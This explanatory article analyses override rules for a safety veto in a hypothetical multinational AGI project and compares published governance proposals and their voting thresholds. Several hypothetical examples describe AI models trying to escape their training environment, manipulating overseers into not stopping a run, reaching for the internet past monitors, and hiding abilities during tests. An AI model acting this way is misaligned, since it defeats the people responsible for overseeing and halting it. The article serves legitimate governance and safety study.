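# Override rules for a safety veto in a state-funded AGI consortium

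## What are a safety veto and an override in a state-funded AGI project?

A safety veto is the legal power of an expert body to stop an AI project's work until the project meets stated safety conditions. An override is a lawful decision by the governments behind the project to continue despite the veto. Both ideas come up in the debate over whether several governments should jointly fund and direct the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a consortium. The consortium's safety staff could disagree with the governments funding it, which would want results, and the override rules determine whose decision stands.

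AGI usually means a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can, but there is no agreed test for it. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither man offered a definition or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). If a founding treaty tells experts to step in "when AGI is near", members may disagree about whether it has already arrived, so the treaty needs measurable triggers.

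### Why governments might build it together

*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research group Forethought, collects much of the case for a joint project, although Forethought presents the papers as close to work in progress and does not plan to develop them further. Forethought thinks a US-led project that included other states would carry significantly less catastrophic risk than a purely American one, partly because fewer people have a reason to cut corners to stay ahead of a rival if the most advanced work all happens in one place. It also worries that AI systems that improve AI systems might advance so fast that the first project to reach AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. It would prefer a coalition of democracies in that position, under arrangements that everyone understands to be temporary.

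Many governments have a simpler motive. They cannot afford to build AGI alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power (a country with real resources that is not a superpower) can match American or Chinese AI by itself. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, warned in November 2026 that Europe's progress would be "at the mercy of others" if it depended on foreign AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

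These motives are less compatible than they seem. A state that joins to lower the risk of catastrophe should welcome a body that can stop the work, but one that joins to catch up will see every week of a halt as lost ground and want a way to end it. Most members would presumably hold both views, and the balance between them would shift with events.

### What a halt can stop

The *safety body* is the board or office, inside the project or alongside it, responsible for judging whether the work is safe. A *halt* is an order to stop an activity, such as a training run, an internal deployment or a release, until stated conditions hold.

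In a training run, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model (its weights) until its output fits the training data or scores well on set tasks. A large run takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, so a halted run can usually resume from the latest copy. Stopping delays the run and leaves machines idle.

Internal deployment is the stage when the project's own staff use a model, for example to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside has access. It is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see it. Forethought names the ability to do AI research as the sort of capability an international project should limit, and a model with that ability would first use it during internal deployment, to work on its own successor.

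A release gives outsiders access to the model. If they reach it through servers that the project controls, the project can cut them off again. If the project publishes the weights, anyone may have a copy by the next day, and a halt would come too late. The list of stages in the charter matters because a safety body that could halt only releases would have no power over a model that staff already use to design the next one.

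A safety body has a safety veto if the law obliges the project to obey its order to halt. An override is a lawful decision by the member governments to overrule that order, and the veto is *absolute* if they have no power to do so. A halt can also end without an override. The safety body may lift it because the project has met the conditions, a government may break the law by defying it, or the members may amend the treaty to abolish the veto. The possibility of amendment makes "absolute" a matter of degree. If a simple majority can amend the treaty in a month, an absolute veto is in effect one that a simple majority can override in a month.

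### Advising, halting and permitting a restart

People who talk about giving experts "a say" over AI tend to conflate several powers. An advisory body can tell the project that a run looks dangerous, and the project has to listen and perhaps answer, but it can then go ahead. A body with the power to halt can make the project stop. Whether the same body decides when work restarts is a separate question, which drafters can easily leave open by accident.

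A safety veto can become merely advisory if someone other than the safety body can permit a restart. Suppose a safety body halts a training run because the monitoring software misses some of the model's attempts to reach the internet, and it requires the software to be fixed before the run resumes. Two weeks later, the project's director reports that the engineers have fixed it. If only the safety body can certify the repair, the halt stands until the safety body agrees. If the director can certify it, the director decides how long the halt lasts. If a council of member governments can certify it by simple majority, the council can in effect override the veto by that majority, even if the treaty elsewhere requires a two-thirds vote for an override.

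### The default rule

The default rule determines what happens when the safety body does nothing or cannot agree. Work either continues unless the body stops it or stops unless the body approves it.

Suppose a seven-member board needs four votes for any decision, and the project wants to start a large training run. Three members think the run is too dangerous, two think it is fine, and two think the evidence is too thin to judge. If work continues unless the board stops it, a motion to halt gets three votes and fails, so the run starts. If work stops unless the board approves it, a motion to approve gets two votes and fails, so the run does not start. Only the default differs between the two cases. The two undecided members determine the outcome unintentionally by supporting neither motion, and members will often be undecided about a new technology.

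The default also changes everyone's incentives before the vote. If work continues by default, the project benefits from giving the board late or muddled test results, because a confused board won't halt anything. If work stops by default, the project has to produce evidence good enough to win four votes.

The stricter rule also has drawbacks. If the board cannot fill its seats, the project stops by accident. A member state could slow the others down through a friendly appointee who keeps withholding approval. Governments would also need an override whenever the experts failed to reach a decision, and might get used to overriding.

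Under a mixed rule, work continues by default between capability thresholds and stops by default at each one. OpenAI proposed a rule like this in *People must remain in control of the future*, under which developers would have to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests locating the thresholds with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, and judging the first of them mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. It concedes that applying such standards will take some judgment. In a consortium, whoever makes those judgments holds much of the power that the veto is supposed to confer, and a government that wants fewer halts could argue for higher thresholds.

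### Limits on an override, and the dilemma behind them

Some arrangements fall between an absolute veto and no veto by letting governments overrule a halt only under certain conditions. A *supermajority* rule requires more than a simple majority of votes, for instance two thirds. If votes are weighted by funding instead of each state having one vote, a large enough funder could block an override alone. A *waiting period* sets a fixed time after the halt before an override can take effect, so that governments cannot act on their initial alarm or impatience. A *reasons requirement* obliges governments to state in writing why they are overruling the safety body. A treaty could combine all of these, or apply them only to the most serious halts.

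The case for such half-measures is that both extremes may fail. Governments would be paying for the project and, on some accounts, staking their security on it. If they cannot lawfully overrule a halt, they may refuse to join, or they may join and then ignore a halt when it matters. If they can overrule it with an ordinary vote, the veto may protect nobody, because it makes a difference only when the governments want to continue work that the safety body wants to stop, and that is when they have the strongest motive to get rid of the veto.

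People who trust the experts' judgment and doubt the governments' will tend to favor an absolute veto, but they still have to explain why the governments would accept it. People who think a halt could be disastrous, by letting a less careful rival build AGI first, will want a quick override. The disagreement is partly about AI risk and partly about how states behave under legal constraints.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

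No AGI consortium existed at the end of 2026, and as far as public reporting goes, no group of governments was negotiating one. The nearest thing was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls the launch historic. Under the plan described in Libnanews's *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states would own a non-profit laboratory. Private partners have pledged 800 million euros over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The states are considering 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics chips running day and night. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as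 the expected start.

EFAI is organised much like an AGI consortium, but it has not declared AGI as its aim. Its founders talk about models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science. Its advisory committee will help choose the management, the first research themes and the rules for sharing out public computing time, but none of these advisory powers lets it halt work. As of December, the states had not yet set up the consortium that will own EFAI, so they could still write a safety veto into its statutes, though nothing in the launch coverage suggests that they intend to.

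Europeans have argued for years about a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that twelve states founded by treaty in 1954. Von der Leyen took up the phrase in February 2025. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, object that the Commission has applied it to supercomputers and research grants that have none of the features that made CERN work: a binding treaty, public money only, and independence from industry and from any single government. EFAI has industrial partners, so it would fail to meet at least the public-money condition. Even an exact copy of CERN would not settle the question of a veto, because each CERN member sends a scientific delegate and a political one to the governing body, which gives scientists a voice in decisions but no separate power to stop them.

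Other governments have funded safer AI without building it jointly. Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). A single consortium that absorbs the leading laboratories is still hypothetical. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reportedly described one to his staff but preferred an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

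In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November, and to open a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An incident channel lets the two countries share information after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't give either the power to stop the other's training run. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

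Wider groups of states have produced declarations. The French-led one covered in Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* promises early-warning systems and shared information but is not binding. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU on controlling frontier models as "just a call to action".

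The White House accord of 29 September 2026 comes closest to the daily work of safety bodies, though it concerns companies. President Trump and six AI firms signed the voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The firms agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no common auditor and that the accord prescribes no single testing method. The team, auditor and committee can all find faults, and the committee is responsible for seeing that the firm repairs them, but none of them can bind the firm against its own board, let alone bind a government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,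 summarized the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Firms do sometimes stop, as when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that same month, but OpenAI could also end that pause itself.

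## Who could halt the project, and who could restart it, in the published proposals?

Researchers have published several plans for a government-run AGI project, as well as draft treaties that would restrict such work. These documents usually have more pages on membership, money and data centers than on who can stop the work. They differ widely on who can order a halt, whether the project has to obey, who can lift the halt and by what vote, and whether governments can overrule it. One proposal gives an expert board the final decision, while another would let a single state cancel the experts' order.

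### Governments voting by share

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the consortium of governments that built an international satellite network from the 1960s. The project would have nine founding members. Five (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on a board of governors, with votes weighted by equity. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AGI.

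Forethought wants such a project partly because one with no close rivals could stop without being overtaken. It thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable once AI systems start to speed up AI research. It would gladly accept AGI arriving earlier if the developers had more control over the process, including the ability to stop and start. Yet its plan includes no safety body and gives nobody the job of calling a pause. The only expert committee in the draft treaty would decide, if necessary, whether the project had reached AGI.

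A pause would therefore depend on the governors. Major decisions, which include deploying a model and releasing its weights, need two thirds of their votes. Everything else needs a simple majority, which the US would hold on its own. Neither the main text nor the draft treaty lists stopping a training run among its examples of major decisions, so as things stand the US could decide alone whether a run continued. It is also unclear whether "deployment" includes use by the project's own staff.

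A model cannot be deployed until two thirds of the votes favor it, so a large enough minority of governments could block deployment indefinitely. Safety experts have no veto at this stage, so the governments, which make the decision themselves, have nothing to override. The main text also requires the consent of two thirds of the founding members, whereas the draft treaty counts only votes by equity. A negotiator who worked from the treaty text alone would omit the rule that protects the smaller founders.

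The draft treaty also commits the project to a responsible scaling policy, which the governments would agree by a two-thirds vote. AI companies' existing policies of this kind list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards developers must have in place before going further, so the project's policy could include a rule to stop training. Someone would then have to judge whether a model had reached the threshold, and the draft treaty does not assign that job to anyone. If the judgment is an ordinary decision, the US could make it alone. But the treaty's list of major decisions includes "enforcement of Intelsat for AGI's agreements". If that phrase covers the scaling policy, enforcing a stop would take two thirds of the votes, and a blocking minority could keep a dangerous run going. Forethought was probably thinking of a member that trains a forbidden model at home, but the wording also fits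 a halt to the project's own training.

Members' own AI work would face a clearer check than the project's. A member would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The project itself is supposed to go on to develop superintelligence, and no outside body would have to approve its training runs. The contractor might have its own scaling policy, but the draft treaty has no clause on whether the company could halt the project under that policy.

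If the founders added a safety veto, two thirds of the votes could remove it, because amending the treaty takes the same majority as any other major decision.

### Kill switches

Forethought's proposal includes a physical way to stop the work. Half of the project's data centers would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and all would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could access. This is meant to guard against the US, for example, taking full control of the data centers once the project had created AGI.

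The main text does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, every founding member would hold a veto that no vote could overrule. The prime minister of New Zealand, for example, could stop the project over an alarming safety report or a trade dispute, without persuading anyone or giving a reason. A safety body with no legal powers could also obtain a halt by convincing one of the nine leaders.

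If the leaders had to act together, the effect of the rule would depend on how many had to agree. Requiring unanimity wouldn't work, since the US would be unlikely to vote to switch off data centers it had just seized. Forethought proposes a two-thirds threshold for a related safeguard. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights, give each founding member a part, and permit decryption only when two thirds of the founders agree. The same threshold for the switches would let six founders shut the project down without American consent. However, one worried government could no longer act alone, and assembling six leaders might take longer than an emergency allows.

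The switches would also have to work across borders, because a government can already cut the power to data centers on its own soil. To restrain the US, foreign leaders would need a device that could shut down machines inside the US and withstand the US government's attempts to remove it. Forethought's main text does not describe such a device.

The encryption rule may control restarts as much as the switches control halts. If one leader shut everything down and the others wanted to resume, the engineers would need the saved copies of the weights. If those copies were encrypted, two thirds of the founders, or six governments, would have to agree before anyone could load them. Resuming a run is not among the listed major decisions, so it would otherwise seem to need only a simple majority of the votes. Forethought does not present the two safeguards as a pair, and the effect would depend on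 whether the encryption covered the copies saved during training. Neither safeguard appears in the draft treaty, so it is unclear whether a leader who used a switch would be exercising a right or breaking the agreement.

### Expert boards that only advise

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives safety experts a formal role but no power to stop anything. The paper is a blueprint written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The proposed institution would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years. Its initial members would be European states and close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

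Political representatives of the member states would sit on the institution's highest board. Their votes could partly reflect each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Two independent expert boards would advise them. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the institution and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to scale up a program or distribute a model more widely. It would also help write a Safety and Security Framework, which would set safeguards for models that pass certain capability thresholds. For example, a model that had become good enough at synthetic biology might need extra monitoring. The member states would have the final vote on the framework.

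If the Scaling and Deployment Board advised against a large scale-up, the member states could approve it anyway. They would need the same majority as usual, because nothing in the governance chapters raises the voting threshold when the experts object. The experts would still have some influence, since they report directly to the states rather than through the institution's management. A representative who ignored a written warning would have trouble defending that decision if the warning proved right.

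One sentence in the blueprint could support a stronger role for the Scaling and Deployment Board. Under it, the member states approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions proposed by" the board. If the states could act *only* on its proposals, the board could in effect veto a scale-up by declining to propose it. Petropoulos and colleagues probably did not intend this, since elsewhere they describe the board as advisory and leave ultimate control with the member countries. But negotiators who wanted to give the experts this power could do so by adding a few words.

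They prefer politicians on the top board because, they argue, AI is becoming political and even geopolitical. They think it is better to be open about this than to set up a board that looks neutral but is subject to hidden political influence. The same argument counts against safety vetoes, since the power to halt a project worth billions would make seats on the safety body worth fighting over. Their own two expert boards would still be partly exposed to political influence, because the member states would choose the first members and would have to approve or appoint later ones.

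An Executive Director, not politicians, would run the day-to-day work. The Executive Director would have power over the other directors and could presumably stop a training run and restart it the same day. The Director of Security and the Scaling and Deployment Board would share responsibility for making sure that staff follow the safety framework, but the governance chapters give them no power to shut down a run that violates it.

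The blueprint leaves room for a safety veto to be added later. Petropoulos and colleagues want a Responsible Governance Plan that lists triggers in advance, along with the new checks the institution will adopt when it reaches each one. A veto could be one of those checks, although they do not suggest it. One example of a trigger is a model release with such high stakes that it needs additional oversight. Governments would then have agreed on the new checks before the crisis, instead of negotiating them under what they expect to be tremendous pressure.

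### An expert board with the last word

The strongest safety veto is in a plan for a project backed by only one government. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US has brought AGI development under its direct control, but takes no position on whether it should. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to work out how such a project could reduce its risks.

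In her plan, a junior engineer who suspects that a model is trying to break out of its training environment, or is learning to manipulate its overseers, could have the run stopped immediately. Senior staff would take turns as the designated person who carries out the instruction. While on duty they would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping the run. The engineer might then have an hour to write a justification for the project's internal compliance and risk monitoring teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. The board would have final authority to resume the run or extend the pause.

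Hastings-Woodhouse points to Toyota, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it, and to construction and manufacturing firms that let workers refuse to continue in hazardous conditions. However, an AGI project has more enemies than a car factory, and an insider could use the same power for sabotage. She thinks requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would reduce this danger. She also describes a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would quickly review. Whether this review would be fast enough depends on how suddenly an AI system could escape control, which she treats as an open question.

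The procedure is weakest in the early hours, because the board gets involved only if nobody resolves the concern at a lower level. A manager who wants to restart the run could declare the problem fixed before the board hears about it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can teach a model to hide bad behavior, but she does not specify who decides that a concern has been resolved.

The board would consist mainly of technical experts under civilian leadership, and Congress would give it authority by statute. She suggests copying the appointment process of two American nuclear safety bodies, whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms. One of them, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can only make recommendations to the Department of Energy, whereas the AGI board's decisions would bind the project.

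Even if nobody had raised an alarm, the project would also need the board's approval before pre-training (the long initial run), before post-training (the later tuning), before internal deployment, and whenever a model was about to gain access to more systems, data or computing power. At each of these checkpoints, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in the setting where they want to use it. A supermajority of the board would have to accept the safety case. Resuming training after a pause would also take a supermajority.

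Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, work stops by default at every checkpoint, and a halt that reaches the board continues unless enough members vote to resume. The proposal does not fix the size of the board or the exact fraction of votes needed. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, resuming would take four votes, so two members could keep a run stopped for as long as they stayed unconvinced.

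Hastings-Woodhouse's report gives no one the power to overrule the board. The President can order an immediate halt to training, for example because a rival state has reacted with alarm to American progress, but the plan does not let the President order a restart. It requires a safety case before training resumes and makes no exception for halts the President ordered. Taken literally, this means a President who stopped a run to calm a diplomatic crisis might need a supermajority of technical experts to restart it, even though Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to stay out of geopolitics. She probably did not intend this, and a statute would need to specify who can lift each kind of halt.

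Applied to a consortium, her proposal would give the board an absolute veto. The government's remaining options would be slow and political. Congress could amend or repeal the law that created the board, and a President could fill vacant seats with people more willing to take risks.

The board would probably use the veto often. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that researchers cannot yet write convincing safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that the project should insist on them anyway. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary, and accepts that her rules would delay AGI until the science improves. If the US had to pause for a long time, she thinks it should tell China, ideally with evidence of the capabilities that caused concern, and try to negotiate a treaty instead of overriding the veto. She concedes that no clear line separates technical safety from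 strategy, and that fear of a competitor could affect how much risk the board tolerates. Pressure to continue could therefore influence the experts directly and weaken the veto without anyone overruling it.

### A council where one state can cancel a halt

The clearest override comes from a draft treaty to prevent a race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the text with commentary. The US and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The treaty's aim is the opposite of an AGI project's, although Scher and colleagues suggest that a cautious, globally monitored development project might be one of the conditions for eventually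 lifting the ban. But the treaty, like a consortium, needs a rule for what happens when technical staff order a stop and a government objects.

Under the draft, a run in the monitored range needs advance written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side can refuse. Once the run has started, the Coalition Technical Body can order a pause if monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behavior. The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. Experts would control both the halt and the restart, which closes the gap that Hastings-Woodhouse leaves in the first hours.

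However, the technical body sits below an Executive Council, whose initial members are the US and China. The council makes its own decisions by consensus, but any one member can veto a decision by the technical body. If the technical body paused a Chinese training run, China could cancel the order by itself, and the US could do the same for an American run. Article III, which creates the veto, sets no waiting period and doesn't require the member to give reasons. One clause gives the council a veto over the technical body's "recommendations", while another gives each member a veto over its "decisions". The commentary supports the broader reading. According to Scher and colleagues, the technical body can act quickly, but any council member can veto its decisions.

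The proposal presumably gives both countries a veto because neither would sign without one. It argues that no agreement is viable without both and that decision-making has to reflect geopolitical reality. The veto cancels decisions by the technical body, but it does not by itself legalize a run above the 10²⁴ ceiling, which the treaty bans directly. If a government abused its veto, the other side's inspectors could refuse to approve its next run. In a serious case, the other side could turn to sanctions or to the proposal's stronger measures against anyone building superintelligence.

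The draft does let experts tighten some limits temporarily without the governments' agreement. When waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The rule covers general limits, not orders to pause a particular run, so a state that wants to resume its own run need not wait.

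The council's membership has changed between versions. *Article III*, an earlier draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a council of fifteen states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. That council would have to approve the technical staff's recommendations before they took effect. In the two-member version, a technical decision stands until a government objects. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, still describes a council made up initially of the US and China, acting by unanimous consensus.

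A consortium that copied the two-member rule would get a very weak veto. If each of nine founding members could cancel a halt, the experts could stop the project only when no government objected. Forethought's kill switches would have the opposite effect if each leader could use one alone, since any of the nine could then stop the work against the wishes of the rest.

### Halts without a named decision-maker

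The older plans are clearer about stopping than about who would order it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, enforced by a ban on large training runs everywhere else. The facility would first build provably safe models that match existing capabilities, and only then slowly build more capable ones. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs, which is in principle a very strict default.

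Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would decide whether a proof is good enough. They describe no vote on stopping or restarting the project and no way for governments to appeal, and they explicitly set aside political feasibility. If the monopoly held, members would lose less by pausing than they would in a race, because no rival could lawfully catch up in the meantime. Governments would therefore have a weaker motive to override a pause, though they would still have to justify budgets and deliver benefits.

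*Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, comes a little closer to a rule by saying that innovation could go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe and beneficial. This could mean that each group must agree separately, which would give both the experts and the leaders an absolute veto. It could also mean that the two groups vote together in one assembly, where the leaders could outvote the experts. A treaty would have to specify which.

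Other proposals would postpone the project, and with it the question of who could halt or restart it. *A Narrow Path* begins with national measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years, followed by international institutions to keep those measures in place. Scher and colleagues reject joint development as a near-term answer, and mention both MAGIC and the "CERN for AI" advocated by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, among the alternatives. They argue that nobody yet knows how to align an advanced AI with human values, so putting an international body in charge would not make the work safe. On that view, governments shouldn't start a project that would need an override.

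### The proposals compared

| Plan | Who can order a halt | Who can lift it, and by what vote | Can governments overrule a safety body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, international AGI project | Governments by vote; founding members' leaders through kill switches, with no rule on acting alone | Governments by vote; no rule for restarting after a kill switch | The plan has no safety body to overrule |
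| Petropoulos and colleagues, CERN for AI | No express power; member states approve major scaling decisions | Member states, by weighted supermajority for major decisions | The expert boards only advise, so the states can ignore them |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, US-only project | Technical staff, the expert board and the President | The expert board, by supermajority | No |
| Scher and colleagues, treaty against superintelligence | The technical body | The technical body, when it considers the run safe | Yes, any single council member can |
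| Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC | No one named; work stops without proof of safety | No one named | No rule |

Several of these plans require a supermajority to go ahead. Forethought requires one from governments before deployment, and Hastings-Woodhouse requires one from the experts at each checkpoint. None of the five plans requires governments to find extra votes because a safety body has objected, or to wait before overruling a halt. Engineers give written justifications when they stop a run or want to restart it, but no government has to publish its reasons for overruling the experts.

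The only explicit override in the table is the single-state veto, which belongs to a treaty against superintelligence and requires no supermajority, waiting period or statement of reasons. For an AGI project, these three limits are so far ideas borrowed from other fields, such as constitutional and treaty law.

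## How many votes should it take to override a halt?

Under a supermajority rule, a halt stands unless enough governments vote to end it. Governments that want to keep the halt only have to withhold enough votes to leave the others short of the threshold. The smallest group that can do this is a *blocking minority*, and a state deciding whether to accept an override rule should ask which groups could form one.

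If nine states have one vote each, a rule requiring "at least two thirds" takes six votes to override a halt, so any four states can keep the halt in place. A three-quarters rule takes seven votes, so any three states can block the override. If the treaty instead requires "more than two thirds", an override also takes seven votes, because six is exactly two thirds of nine.

### Two thirds of which votes?

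Forethought's plan for an AGI project has no safety body and so no override, but its shares and voting rules show how an override could work. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. A further 10% would go to countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to later members, including companies. The founders could apply the plan's two-thirds rule to overriding a halt, with each per cent counting as one vote.

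If members cast all 100 points, an override needs 66.7. The US and the other founders hold 67, so they could narrowly override a halt even if every outsider voted to keep it. But they would have to be almost unanimous, because any founder with more than a third of a point could block the override by voting with the outsiders. The eight smaller founders would hold just under two points each on average, so most of them could do this.

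The full 100 points will rarely be cast, though. Companies may buy equity but get no votes, and nobody can vote with unsold shares. The countries in good standing may not have votes either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If only the founders vote, the US has 52 of the 67 points, or 78%, and could override the safety body even if the other eight founders all objected.

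| States that vote | Total points | US share | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 68% | None |
| Founders and states that have bought all the later equity | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| All of these | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The US can override a halt alone unless other states together cast more than 26 points. The smaller founders can supply at most 15, so more than 11 must come from states outside the founding group. Forethought wants companies to be able to invest, partly to make the plan more acceptable to the private sector. If companies bought most of the later equity, the other states might never exceed 26 points.

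Drafters could close this gap by requiring two thirds of all equity, sold or unsold, instead of two thirds of the votes cast. Every share without a vote would then count in favor of the halt. If only the founders had joined, an override would need 66.7 of their 67 points, so almost any founder could block it. A two-thirds rule could therefore let one government decide or require nearly all nine to agree, depending on which total is used. Forethought's draft treaty requires two thirds of "vote share" without specifying the total.

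The founders' consent rule, which appears only in the plan's main text, would also close the gap. It requires six of the nine founders to agree, however large the US share is. Suppose the safety body halts a run because a model has been hiding its abilities during tests, and the US wants to restart it for fear that a rival will catch up. Under the main text, the US would have to persuade five other founders. Under the draft treaty, with only the founders voting, it could restart the run alone.

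The founders' test also changes who can block an override. The four founders chosen for their place in the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would have exactly enough votes to do so if they voted together. The five intelligence partners would be one vote short of an override on their own. In either version, the other members could not override a halt that the US wanted to keep, because they hold at most 48 points between them.

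### Counting states, money or both

Few large funders will accept one vote per state, and small states have reason to distrust votes weighted by money. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarizes research on this trade-off. It is a rough note, based on about 20 hours of reading and partly on conversations with language models, so its details need checking before anyone uses them to draft a treaty. According to the note, powerful states join organizations with weighted votes more readily, but weaker members are at higher risk of exploitation and members comply less. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because it wanted weighted votes and did not get them.

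Smaller allies have accepted weighted voting elsewhere. The UK holds about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and the Netherlands holds about 1%. Forethought takes this as tentative evidence that weighted voting could work among Western allies, although states may accept it only in lending institutions. An outvoted state risks more in a vote on a halt, because it might face a danger it had tried to stop instead of losing some money on a loan.

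In a weighted system, a state can block a decision alone once its share of the votes exceeds the gap between the threshold and 100%, so raising the threshold gives the largest funder this power first. The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of votes to amend its rules or change members' quotas, and the US is the only country with enough votes to block those decisions alone. In Forethought's AGI project, the US could block alone under any threshold above 48%. Above that level, raising the threshold further would not increase US blocking power and would only make it easier for other states to block.

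A *double majority* requires both a share of the states and a share of the money or population. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, normally needs 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so the three largest members can't stop a proposal by themselves. Forethought's combination of equity and founders' consent is also a double majority.

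A less well-known Council rule best fits a safety veto. The share of states that must agree rises from 55% to 72% when a proposal does not come from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, whose job is to make proposals. A consortium could likewise require a simple majority to resume a run that its safety body has cleared and a much larger one to resume a run that the body still opposes.

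There is good reason to set the override threshold above the project's ordinary voting thresholds. Under Forethought's plan, deploying a model already takes two thirds of the votes. If overriding a halt on deployment also took two thirds, the governments would need no more votes to deploy over the safety body's objection than without it.

### The largest member plus a fixed share

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Forethought uses as its model, limited its dominant member in a different way. Its interim agreements, signed in 1964, allocated votes by each member's estimated telephone traffic, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains. This gave the US 60.1%. Negotiators capped the combined votes of new members at 17%, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. But if members could not agree on one of fourteen important matters, a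 decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the US needed the support of at least one European member.

For some of these matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans therefore could not block a decision permanently, but the US still needed some support from allies.

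The fixed share has one clear advantage over two thirds of the votes cast, in that the US could never reach it alone, however few other members voted. With Forethought's equity shares and only the founders voting, under a rule of "the US plus 12.5" the US would need allies with 12.5 of the other founders' 15 points. The fixed share would need adjusting as new members joined, because it would be hard to meet in a project of nine members and easy to meet in a project of fifty.

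The drop in required votes after 60 days would be a poor model for a safety override. It suited disputes over budgets and launches, where the main danger was endless deadlock. Here it would let governments that wanted to resume a dangerous run wait until they needed fewer allies to override the halt, even though nothing about the run had changed.

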